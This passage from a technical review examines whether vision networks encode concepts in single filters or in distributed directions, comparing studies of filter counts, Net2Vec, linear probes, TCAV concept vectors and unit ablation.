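For each class, they then fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that scores an object by a weighted sum of its inputs. The SVM's 256 weights are a direction in the layer's activation space. They ranked the filters by absolute weight, kept the top k, and fitted a new SVM to those k filters. They tried 17 values of k between 1 and 256 and recorded how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the AP achieved with all 256.

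The table gives their results for ten of the 20 classes. The last column gives results for the same network after further training on PASCAL. The share of objects in each class comes from the counts in Everingham and Winn (2007), *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*.

| Class | Share of objects | Filters for 50% of full AP | Filters for 90% | Filters for 90%, after further training |
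|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 37% | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 3% | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 10% | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Dog | 4% | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| Bicycle | 3% | 3 | 35 | 30 |
| Bottle | 4% | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 2% | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Bird | 4% | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 2% | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 2% | 25 | 100 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that most classes need around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90% of full performance. They conclude that conv5 is mostly a distributed code, with a few filters that resemble grandmother cells.

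The single filter for "person" is weaker evidence of a dedicated unit than it looks. People make up 37% of the objects, so a filter with random responses would have an AP of about 0.37, and the target of half the full AP can be no more than 0.5. The result for cats is more impressive, because two filters reached half the full AP, while a random filter would have an AP of only about 0.03.

The larger counts are probably too high. Agrawal and colleagues tested no filter counts between 50 and 80, so a class listed at 80 might need only 51. Ranking filters by weight also does not find the smallest set that works. If two filters respond almost identically, both may get large weights even though the second adds nothing. The count also depends heavily on the layer and target. In the last layer before the output, after further training, 18 of the 20 classes reached 50% with a single unit, while the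 number needed for 90% ranged from 2 to 40.

The counts do not show whether each filter also serves many classes, as it would in a fully distributed code. To measure this, Agrawal and colleagues listed the 50 highest-ranked filters for each class and counted the filters that each pair of lists shared. They found little overlap, though related classes shared more, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code. But the small overlap seems to mean that different classes use largely different groups of filters, and that the code is therefore not fully distributed.

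The overlap could not have been very low, however, because the twenty lists of 50 have 1,000 entries drawn from only 256 filters. The average filter therefore appears on almost four lists, and the average overlap between two lists cannot be less than about 15%. Two random lists would share 19.5% of their entries on average. The result counts against a common pool of filters that serves every class, but many filters must still be on the lists of several classes.

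### Filters as detectors of parts

A layer that encodes objects across many filters may still encode each of their parts in a single filter. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object and an AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection.

They treated every local peak in a filter's map as a detection and its height as the score. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the labelled part was at least 0.4. The region of the image that affects a conv5 response is usually much larger than a part, so for each filter and part they also fitted a correction that moved and resized the detected box. This correction raised the average AP of the best single filter from 0.06 to 0.19.

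They then searched for the best group of filters for each part, pooling the detections of all the filters in a group. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 candidate groups. In each of 100 generations, it favours the groups with the highest AP, mixes them and makes random changes.

| Part | AP of best single filter | AP of best group found | Filters in the group |
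|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 0.54 | 0.59 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 0.25 | 0.42 | 34 |
| Aeroplane body | 0.29 | 0.46 | 49 |
| Horse's ear | 0.06 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Average of 105 parts | 0.19 | 0.24 | 19 |

The average gain of 0.05 is modest and probably somewhat inflated, since Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose the groups and measured their AP on the same images, which the network had also seen in training. They did this deliberately, to give parts the best chance to emerge. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a group with an AP above 0.3, their threshold for saying a part had emerged. For 71 parts, some group found more than half of the examples, but often with many false alarms.

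They also asked how many filters correspond to a part that a person can name. For each filter and kind of object, two annotators looked at the ten pictures that activated the filter most, and named a concept if the highlighted areas covered the same thing in at least seven. On average, 7% of the 256 filters matched a part of a given kind of object. Another 13% matched something else, such as a colour, a background or a piece of a part. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

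This test has the usual weakness of relying on top pictures, and it was less strict than AP, with 59 of the labelled parts passing it compared with 34 for AP. The 7% is also an average of shares calculated separately for each kind of object, so the share of filters that match a part of at least one kind may be much higher.

The proportion of filters that matched a part was much higher among those with the most effect on the class score. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter's map to zero at a time and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Only nine filters per class stood out, and 40% of these matched a part. The average class score was 69.2 with all filters in place, and it fell by 48.6 without the nine and by 28.8 without the other 247 or so. The higher proportion among influential filters may explain why earlier researchers who looked at a few striking filters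 thought that part-matching filters were widespread in these networks.

In total, 105 different filters stood out for at least one of the 16 classes. About nine stood out per class, so each of the 105 typically stood out for only one or two classes. This is clearer evidence of specialisation than the overlap between lists of 50, since most filters on such long lists may contribute very little.

### Clusters of whole-layer activations

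Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, hypothesised that networks represent parts by patterns over the whole layer. They showed pictures of vehicles to VGG-16, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, and collected activation vectors at single positions in a layer with 512 filters. They scaled each vector to length 1 and clustered the vectors with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its vectors. This required no labels for parts. After merging similar clusters, they had 176 for cars.

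A cluster works as a part detector if activation vectors close to its centre come from image patches that show the part. For seven labelled points on cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best cluster averaged an AP of 0.45, against 0.38 for the best single filter. An SVM fitted to the labels reached 0.58. The best clusters also beat the best filters on average for the other five types of vehicle. With a denser set of part labels, the gap for cars was wider, with clusters at 0.53 and single filters at 0.36.

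Some of this advantage may not come from combining units. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate set of clusters to each type of vehicle, whereas the network's filters are shared across 1,000 classes. The advantage also depends on the number of clusters. For cars, the average AP was 0.40 with 64 clusters, barely better than the filters, and 0.48 with 512.

A cluster sounds quite different from a direction, but these clusters are nearly directions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, note that if an activation vector **a** and a centre **c** both have length 1, then

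‖**a** − **c**‖² = 2(1 − **a** · **c**)

so the vectors nearest to the centre are exactly those with the highest dot product with it. The remaining difference is the scaling. Dividing by the length of the activation vector means that a faint wheel and a vivid one get the same score if their responses are in the same proportions, while an ordinary direction gives the vivid wheel a higher score. The scaling turned out to be crucial for the clusters, which led Wang and colleagues to suggest that the direction of an activation vector carries the visual information and its length does not.

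### One filter per pose

Recognising a class may take many filters because each filter responds to only some members of the class, or because each also responds to other things. For example, two layers might each have four filters, and cats might appear in four equally common poses. In layer A, each filter responds only to cats in one pose, so it misses three quarters of the cats. In layer B, every cat activates all four filters, and every other picture activates three of them, with all four sets of three equally common. Each filter in B therefore responds to every cat, but also to three quarters of the other pictures.

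Both layers need all four filters to recognise cats perfectly, and the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) separate cats from other pictures in both. The weighted sum is 1 for cats and 0 for other pictures in layer A, and 4 for cats and 3 for other pictures in layer B. An SVM would succeed on either layer with the same number of filters. But only layer B spreads one concept over several units. Layer A has four local detectors, one for each of four kinds of cat, and "cat" is just a name for the whole set. The filter counts that Fong and Vedaldi later made for many more concepts could also come from either kind of encoding.

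The method of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues can only find groups like layer A. It pools detections, so a group responds wherever any of its filters responds, and several weak responses in the same place never add up to a strong one. In layer B, the pooled filters would respond to every picture. The gain of 0.05 is therefore evidence that different filters cover different appearances of a part, which is how Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues interpret it. They also tried combining the individually best filters for each part, using as many as the genetic algorithm had chosen, but this did no better than the single best filter. The top filters often responded to the same view of a part, while the better groups combined filters that found different examples.

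Zhou, Khosla and colleagues also found several units for the same kind of object in a network trained on scenes. It had six units for lamps, each for a particular type, and nine for people at different scales or doing different things.

Wang and colleagues provide the best check on how much this explains. They sorted the car pictures into five viewpoints, tested each separately, and reported the best viewpoint for each labelled point.

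| Detector | Average AP, all viewpoints | Average AP, best viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Best cluster | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SVM fitted to labels | 0.58 | 0.78 |

With the viewpoint fixed, the best single filter did as well as the SVM had done on all viewpoints together. This suggests that many filters are specific to a viewpoint, although some of the improvement may come from choosing the viewpoint in which a part is easiest to see. But the SVM improved by just as much, so its lead over the best filter stayed at 0.20. That lead should have shrunk if varied viewpoints were the main reason combinations do better. Cars seen from the same side still differ in make, colour and lighting, so separate filters for separate appearances could account for some of the remaining gap. Testing this would require knowing whether the filters with large weights respond to the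 same wheels or to different ones.

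## Concept vectors learned over all the filters of a layer

The SVMs in the car experiment beat the best single filter by a wide margin, but the experiment covered only seven points on one type of vehicle. Fong and Vedaldi made the same kind of comparison for nearly every label in Broden. Their method, Net2Vec, learns one weight per filter for each concept, so that the weighted sum of the filters' responses shows where the concept is in an image, or whether it is there. In all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, they fitted vectors for the 682 concepts with pixel labels and for 1,189 concepts at the whole-image level.

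### How Net2Vec fits a vector

The segmentation version, which locates a concept, has five steps.

1. Replace each filter's top 0.5% of responses with 1 and all the others with 0, using the same thresholds as Network Dissection.
2. At each position, multiply each filter's 0 or 1 by that filter's weight wₖ and add up the products.
3. Pass the sum z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns it into a number M between 0 and 1. Mark the position as "wheel", for example, if M is above 0.5.
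4. Compare M with the labels on the training images, and adjust the weights to improve the match.
5. Compute the IoU between the marked and the labelled regions on held-out images.

Suppose three filters have weights of 1.2, 0.8 and −1.5 for "wheel". At a position where only the first two filters pass their thresholds, their weights sum to 2.0 and M is 0.88, so the position counts as wheel. Where only the first and third pass, the sum is −0.3 and M is 0.43, so the position does not count as wheel.

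Step 4 needs some care because most concepts are small. If wheels cover 2% of the average image, a vector that never predicts a wheel is right at 98% of positions. Net2Vec therefore maximises

α Σ M·L + (1 − α) Σ (1 − M)(1 − L)

where L is 1 at positions with the label and 0 elsewhere, and 1 − α is the average share of the image that the concept covers. For wheels, α is 0.98, and each wheel position counts 49 times as much as any other position.

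This formula uses the predicted probability itself, whereas cross-entropy, the standard loss for such a classifier, uses its logarithm. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, point out that this makes the problem non-convex, so training can get stuck on weights that are not the best. They used the same loss to fit vectors to single images. In one layer of DETR, an object detector, the fit failed on 96.6% of the images when every weight started at 1, but on 1.2% when every weight started at 0. A Net2Vec vector may therefore not be the best combination of the layer's filters.

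The classification version predicts only whether an image contains the concept. It averages each filter's raw responses over the image, adds a constant to the weighted sum of these averages, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Half the images contain the concept, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

### Fitted vectors against the best filter

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi compared the fitted vector with the single filter that did best on the training images. In segmentation, the vector did at least as well as the filter for 91.6% of the concepts at conv1 and for 75.7% at conv5. In classification, it did so for about 85% to 90% of the concepts, depending on the layer. The largest gains were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in accuracy, according to the *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*.

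The fall from 91.6% to 75.7% may partly be because more concepts have a filter of their own in deeper layers. But conv1 filters mostly respond to edges and colours, so for most objects even the best single filter there is easy to outperform. The maps also get coarser with depth. Resolution affects the results, since GoogLeNet layers with 14 by 14 positions did better than later layers with 7 by 7.

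The method could have chosen the best filter alone, so a vector that did worse than that filter must have been fit badly or failed to generalize to new images. In segmentation, most of the concepts whose vectors did worse were small, covering around 1% of an image, and a few others had too few examples. In classification, most had fewer than 100 training images. These failures are therefore little evidence about how the layer encodes the concepts.

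To see how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept the F filters with the largest absolute weights and fitted new weights to those alone. In segmentation, performance levelled off at about 8 filters for materials and parts and at about 16 for objects. In classification, it took 40 to 50 filters on average, close to what Agrawal and colleagues had found for 20 classes. The effect of increasing F varied by concept. Segmentation kept improving for "airplane" and "sofa". For "bird" and "cow", it peaked at a small F and then fell slightly, and for "tv monitor" it fell a lot, probably because the extra weights overfitted the training images.

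Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data by solving an artificial task, gained more from combining filters than networks trained on labels did. Counting single-filter detectors would therefore underestimate how much a self-supervised network encodes about Broden's concepts.

The images that most strongly activated the fitted vectors also matched the concept better than those for single filters. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by how strongly they activated conv5's best filter for "train", the first image that showed a train came 27th. Most of the top images for the fitted vector showed trains, and the mistakes, such as buses, looked like trains.

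### How much of the gain the method itself produces

One could object that the comparison is unequal, because in segmentation at conv5 the vector has 256 fitted weights and the single filter has none. Testing on held-out images addresses much of this problem, since weights that only fit noise will do badly on new images, as they did for the rare concepts. But it doesn't remove the advantage that comes from the threshold.

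Because each filter highlights only 0.5% of all positions, its IoU for a large concept must be low. If sky covers 5% of the positions, a single filter's IoU can be at most 0.1, but ten filters that each highlight a different tenth of the sky would together reach 1. The vector therefore easily scores higher than any single filter on concepts that cover a lot of the collection, even if the layer has a filter whose raw response is high all over the sky.

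The threshold also limits what the vector can combine. With 256 filters that each pass 0.5% of the time, an average of only 1.3 filters pass at any one position. The number varies by position, but the method can rarely add up dozens of weak responses because it has already set them to zero. Much of the gain in segmentation probably comes from filters that cover different appearances of a concept, as in the one-filter-per-pose layer, rather than from many filters responding together.

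The classification version has no such threshold, and the vector still scores higher than the best single filter for most concepts. Rotating the averaged responses would not change a fitted vector's best possible score, but it would change which single axis is best. The gap between the vector's score and the filter's therefore measures how far the units' own axes are from a good direction for the concept.

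### Filters that serve several concepts

With 682 concepts and 256 filters, each conv5 filter is the best one for 2.7 concepts on average. Some filters are the best for far more, but the best filter for a concept can still detect it poorly. Fong and Vedaldi list a conv1 filter that is the best for 25 concepts, including "aquarium", "sea", "tent" and "wave". Its IoU is above 0.04, Network Dissection's threshold for a detector, for only seven of them.

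A filter passes their stricter test if its IoU is above 0.15 for more than one concept on both the training and held-out images. Thirteen of the 256 filters in conv5 pass, and the table shows six of them.

| Conv5 filter | Concepts, with IoU on held-out images |
|---|---|
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 109 | Dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
| 111 | Silver screen 0.24, TV monitor 0.17, screen 0.17, monitor 0.15 |
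| 206 | Viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |
| 32 | Swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Each of these filters serves several labels, but in most cases the labels seem related. "Monitor" and "TV monitor" are nearly the same concept, and a viaduct looks much like an aqueduct. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that filter 66 responds to the torso of a grazing animal, and that the last filter responds to round, swirling patterns, for which Broden has no suitable word. A filter can therefore appear to be shared between concepts because several labels cover the same visual pattern. The test only picks up filters that detect each concept fairly well by themselves, so it misses any that contribute a little to many vectors.

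### Similar vectors for similar concepts

Fong and Vedaldi compared the concept vectors in a layer by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest neighbour of "dog" was "cat", with a cosine of 0.81, and the nearest neighbour of "wheel" was "bicycle", with 0.86. Both pairs are sensible, but wheels and bicycles are different things, and the similarity of their vectors may mean that the "wheel" vector largely detects bicycles.

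They then tried the kind of arithmetic that works with word embeddings. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky" (cosine 0.17), "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant" (0.36), and "person" minus "torso" was closest to "foot" (0.12). If 682 vectors pointed in random directions in a space with 256 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, and only the result for "plant" is clearly above that. The nearest vector out of hundreds still has a fitting name in these examples, which is striking, but a handful of examples can't show how often this happens.

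The two versions of Net2Vec also group the concepts differently. In segmentation, animals form one group and vehicles another. In classification, Fong and Vedaldi found that the groups reflected surroundings. Birds were near aeroplanes, and sheep, cows and horses were apart from cats and dogs, which are usually indoors. A vector trained only to classify whether a photograph contains a bird can do well by detecting sky.

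### Information that a vector can read but the network may not use

Net2Vec's classification vectors are linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's activations without changing the network. The term comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). A probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about a concept, but not that training put the information there or that later layers use it.

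A fitted vector can separate classes even in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. A probe on the raw pixels got 8% of the digits wrong, compared with only 2% for a probe on the random layers. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU. Random filters with a nonlinearity produce many different functions of the image, and a fitted vector can combine them usefully.

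Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran the same test with visual concepts, using synthetic images with controlled colour, shape and texture. In an untrained AlexNet, a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer identified the colour perfectly. On another set of images, of large letters made up of small ones, it identified the large letter ("shape") and the small letter ("texture") more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

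They then trained networks to recognise one of these features while the others varied independently. The features irrelevant to the task became harder to read from the network, but accuracy stayed above chance. For example, colour could still be read from a network trained only to name shapes. They also trained networks on images where two features predicted the label equally well. The networks came to represent one feature much better than the other: colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. The better-represented feature was the one that had been easier to read before training.

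This makes a high score for a fitted vector hard to interpret by itself. Some of Net2Vec's success could come from information that passes through any set of filters, and Fong and Vedaldi's comparison does not include an untrained AlexNet to show how much. Their results partly address this problem, because filters with large weights for a concept tend to have a high IoU for it by themselves. If a vector worked by exploiting chance differences among hundreds of unrelated filters, we would not expect its largest weights to fall on filters that already detect the concept. The vector seems to build on partial detectors that anyone could find by studying the filters one at a time.

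But this reply doesn't establish that the network uses the concept. A grass filter whose responses spill over the edges of sheep will overlap with them somewhat, and it can also get a positive weight for "sheep". Even an excellent sheep detector might have no effect on the network's output.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a method that reads a concept and also measures how the class score responds to it. The method needs no pixel labels, so a user can define a concept such as "striped" by collecting pictures of it.

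1. Run the striped pictures and a set of random pictures through the network, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in the activation space, and the vector at right angles to that surface, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV), **v**.
3. Take a picture of a zebra and compute how fast the network's zebra score h would change if its activation vector **a** moved a tiny distance along **v**. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h(**a**) · **v**.
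4. Repeat this for all the zebra pictures. The share with a positive S is the TCAV score, short for "Testing with CAVs".

For a layer with two units, let **v** be (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score for one picture rises by 2 per unit of activation in unit 1 and falls by 1 per unit in unit 2, the gradient is (2, −1) and S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the picture counts towards the TCAV score. For another picture the gradient might be (1, −1), which gives S = −0.2, so it does not count. Because only the sign of S matters, a class that barely responds to stripes can have the same TCAV score as one that depends on them heavily. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

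The classifier in step 2 will find a boundary even for a meaningless set of pictures. Kim and colleagues give every position in the layer its own weight, so a layer the size of AlexNet's conv5 would need 43,264 weights. With that many weights and only 30 pictures of a concept, the classifier can perfectly separate almost any two sets of pictures. To guard against this, they refit the vector against new sets of random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but they removed it because it failed the test.

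The test is useful but fairly easy to pass. If the 500 scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would already be significant, although so small a difference from 0.5 would mean very little. The repeated fits also use the same concept pictures, so if most of the striped pictures happen to show fabric, all 500 vectors will partly represent fabric, and the test will not detect this. Variation from the choice of random pictures is easier to reduce. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that this variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so using four times as many halves the standard deviation.

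Kim and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that moving along this direction means "more of the concept" for every picture. They provide some evidence that fitted directions are related to what the network computes. But they don't test their assumption against alternatives, such as whether a single unit would have done as well as the CAV, so their results don't show whether concepts lie along the units.

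Many of the results for GoogLeNet and the later Inception V3 were as expected. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others revealed biases, such as "female" being relevant to the class "apron". "Arms" came out as more important for dumbbells than the other concepts tested, even with only 30 pictures per concept. This agrees with an earlier finding that computer-generated images of dumbbells included an arm. These results are reassuring, but a method that merely picked up associations in the photographs would also produce them.

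Kim and colleagues ran a better test, in which the right answer was known independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong from network to network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. The accuracy on these showed how much each network relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture rose and fell with this accuracy. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a decision, they correctly picked whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish a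 caption from a picture, but these are much easier to tell apart than stripes and dots.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV showed that the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and this sensitivity is a plausible cause of the error.

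Kim and colleagues also used the accuracy of the classifiers to estimate where in the network each concept is learned. Accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers, while accuracy for colours was high in every layer. However, colour can also be read perfectly from the random filters of untrained networks, so it may not have been learned in any layer.

### Reading a concept and changing it

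A direction that detects a concept well can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. In the table below, a wheel raises unit 1 by 1, and bright light raises both units by 3.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bright, no wheel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bright, wheel | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The weights (1, −1) detect wheels perfectly because subtracting unit 2 cancels the effect of the light, so a good linear classifier will learn them. But adding a wheel to a photograph moves its activation vector along (1, 0). If a class score is minus unit 2, a wheel has no effect on it, yet the derivative along (1, −1) is positive for every photograph, so TCAV gives the highest possible score. If the class score is unit 1 plus unit 2, a wheel raises it by 1, but the derivative along (1, −1) is zero.

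Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed that this happens in real networks. They compared the weights of a linear classifier with the difference of averages, which is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average activation of images without it. In the table, the difference of averages is (1, 0), which is correct. They found the true direction in a network by comparing pairs of images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp added to a picture of a skin lesion. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets they controlled, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, but the classifier separated the images better.

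They then checked the effect on TCAV with synthetic birds. One part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class, and every other part was random, so a network could classify the birds correctly only by using the defining part. In VGG-16 and the more recent EfficientNet, the difference of averages gave the most extreme TCAV score possible, but the scores from the classifiers' vectors did not fully reflect the networks' dependence on that part. In ResNet18, both kinds of vector gave the correct result.

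The difference of averages has a weakness too, because it can mix a concept with something that often accompanies it. If three quarters of the wheel photographs in the example were bright, and only one quarter of the others, the difference would be (2.5, 1.5), which mixes the wheel with the brightness, while the classifier's weights would still be (1, −1). Neither vector is right for every purpose, and Pahde and colleagues themselves recommend classifiers for detecting a concept. *ConEx* (2026), a method that shows which parts of an image contribute to a decision and through which concepts, builds its vectors from the difference of averages.

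Classifiers can also rely on concepts associated with the intended one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes probes that were deliberately built to exploit misleading correlations and were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Accuracy on held-out images is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the intended concept, because those images usually contain the same correlations. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists this among the problems of TCAV, along with scores that shift when the example pictures change slightly and that often disagree between adjacent layers. The derivative adds information that a probe lacks, but its reliability depends on the vector along which it is computed.

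### Concepts that one vector may not cover

Net2Vec and TCAV both give each concept a single vector per layer. If near cars and distant cars activate different filters, the vector for "car" has to compromise between them. Mikriukov and colleagues looked for such differences by fitting a separate vector, which they call a local concept embedding, to each image. A car's vector, for instance, separates the car in one image from the rest of that image. Using six networks, they fitted vectors for 3,212 labelled regions in 19 categories from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and then clustered them.

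The vectors for cars in the two object detectors formed three groups: near, at middle distance and far away. The four classifiers had only the first two groups, perhaps because they had learned from pictures with one large object in the centre. More than 20% of the vectors had a nearest neighbour from another category. Cars, trucks and buses were often mixed up, partly because "truck" includes vans, pickups and large lorries, and partly because some regions carried more than one label.

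The spread of these vectors exaggerates how much the concept varies. A vector fitted to one picture has to separate a car only from the background in that picture, so identical cars on snow and on a dark road can have quite different vectors. Mikriukov and colleagues say that their vectors depend on context, and they use this dependence to search for pictures with similar scenes.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested more directly whether several vectors find a concept better than one does. They averaged the local vectors within each cluster and, for each image, used the cluster average that fitted best. This did about as well as a single Net2Vec vector or slightly better. Averaging all the local vectors of a concept into one did worse than Net2Vec, at about the level of a Net2Vec vector restricted to 16 filters, and the best single filter did worst of all. Concepts do seem to contain subgroups,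 but using one well-fitted vector for all of them reduces performance surprisingly little, even though the best cluster average was chosen separately for each image.

Vision researchers still commonly assume that each concept has one vector, as in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). Researchers studying language models have begun to question this. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) reports that a label such as "negation" can correspond to two different directions in the same model, one in early layers and one in late layers. The average cosine between the two ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Some of these averages come from as few as four models.

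Other concepts have more than two values. *MAxBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding such concepts in language models, cites work in which the days of the week lie on a circle. Researchers changed a model's predictions by moving the activation vector around the circle from one day to another. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can represent "one day later".

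## Removing single units and measuring the damage

A fitted vector can detect beds in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. To find out what a network relies on, researchers remove part of it and measure how much worse it performs, a method called ablation. In 2016, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues zeroed single filters and found about nine per class that stood out. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on the units that respond mainly to one class. They found almost no sign of this, which seemed to undercut the practice of studying striking single units.

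### Removing units and adding noise

Morcos and colleagues define a "single direction" as the activation of one unit, or of a weighted combination of units, in response to an input. They tested a network with two hidden layers and no convolutions, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST; an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10; and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

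They removed a unit by setting its response to zero for every image, which in a convolutional layer means zeroing the whole feature map. They also tried holding each map at its average, which did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, possibly because a ReLU unit often outputs zero anyway, so zero may be a more typical value for it than its average.

In a cumulative ablation, the researchers removed more and more units in random order and recorded the network's accuracy after each step. The faster the accuracy falls, the more the network depends on small sets of units. They averaged the results over ten random orders. In the two convolutional networks, they removed units only from the last three layers.

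Removing units tests only the units' own axes. To test random directions, "On the importance of single directions for generalization" (2018) added noise to all units at once, scaled to how much each unit normally varies, and gradually increased it. The noise moves the activation vector in a random direction.

### Networks that memorise

Morcos and colleagues first used these tests to compare networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had only memorised their training data. If the labels of the training images are shuffled, a network can get them right only by memorising each one, because there is no pattern to learn. A network that memorises should need more of its capacity, so a random disturbance should be more likely to affect a part it relies on.

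The results fit this reasoning. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were also more sensitive to noise. Among 200 networks trained on unshuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

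This is strong evidence that fragility is associated with poor generalisation. The memorising networks were more fragile along random directions as well as along single units. Morcos and colleagues did not test whether removing a unit does more damage than removing a random direction, so this part of their work doesn't favour either units or directions as the way networks encode concepts.

### Class selectivity and importance

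They then measured how strongly each unit prefers one class. For every class, they averaged the unit's response over all the test images of that class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The selectivity index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A CIFAR-10 unit that averages 8 for aeroplanes and 2 for each of the other nine classes has a selectivity of 0.6. The index can miss useful information. If a unit always gives 8 for five of the ten classes and 0 for the rest, μ_rest, the mean for the other nine classes, is 3.6 and the selectivity is only 0.38, even though the unit perfectly separates one half of the classes from the other.

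Selective units were generally no more important to the network than other units, as measured by how much the test loss rose when they were removed. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in loss was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

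On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers could also create a negative correlation alone, because selectivity rises with depth while removing units does more damage in early layers. The results still support the weaker finding that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which counts the information a unit carries about several classes.

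They also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalisation. Units in the networks trained with it were much less selective, and those networks withstood ablation better. Based on all these results, they suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods based on studying such units may be misleading.

However, they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and they say that their results may not carry over to features. This matters for concepts because a perfect wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity may be low even though that single unit fully encodes wheels. Network Dissection would count it as a clean detector, but the selectivity index would rank it below a unit that responds to one class for no identifiable reason.

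### The bed unit and the average over 365 classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their best-known example is unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowers the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy falls by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

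Both results can hold because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365

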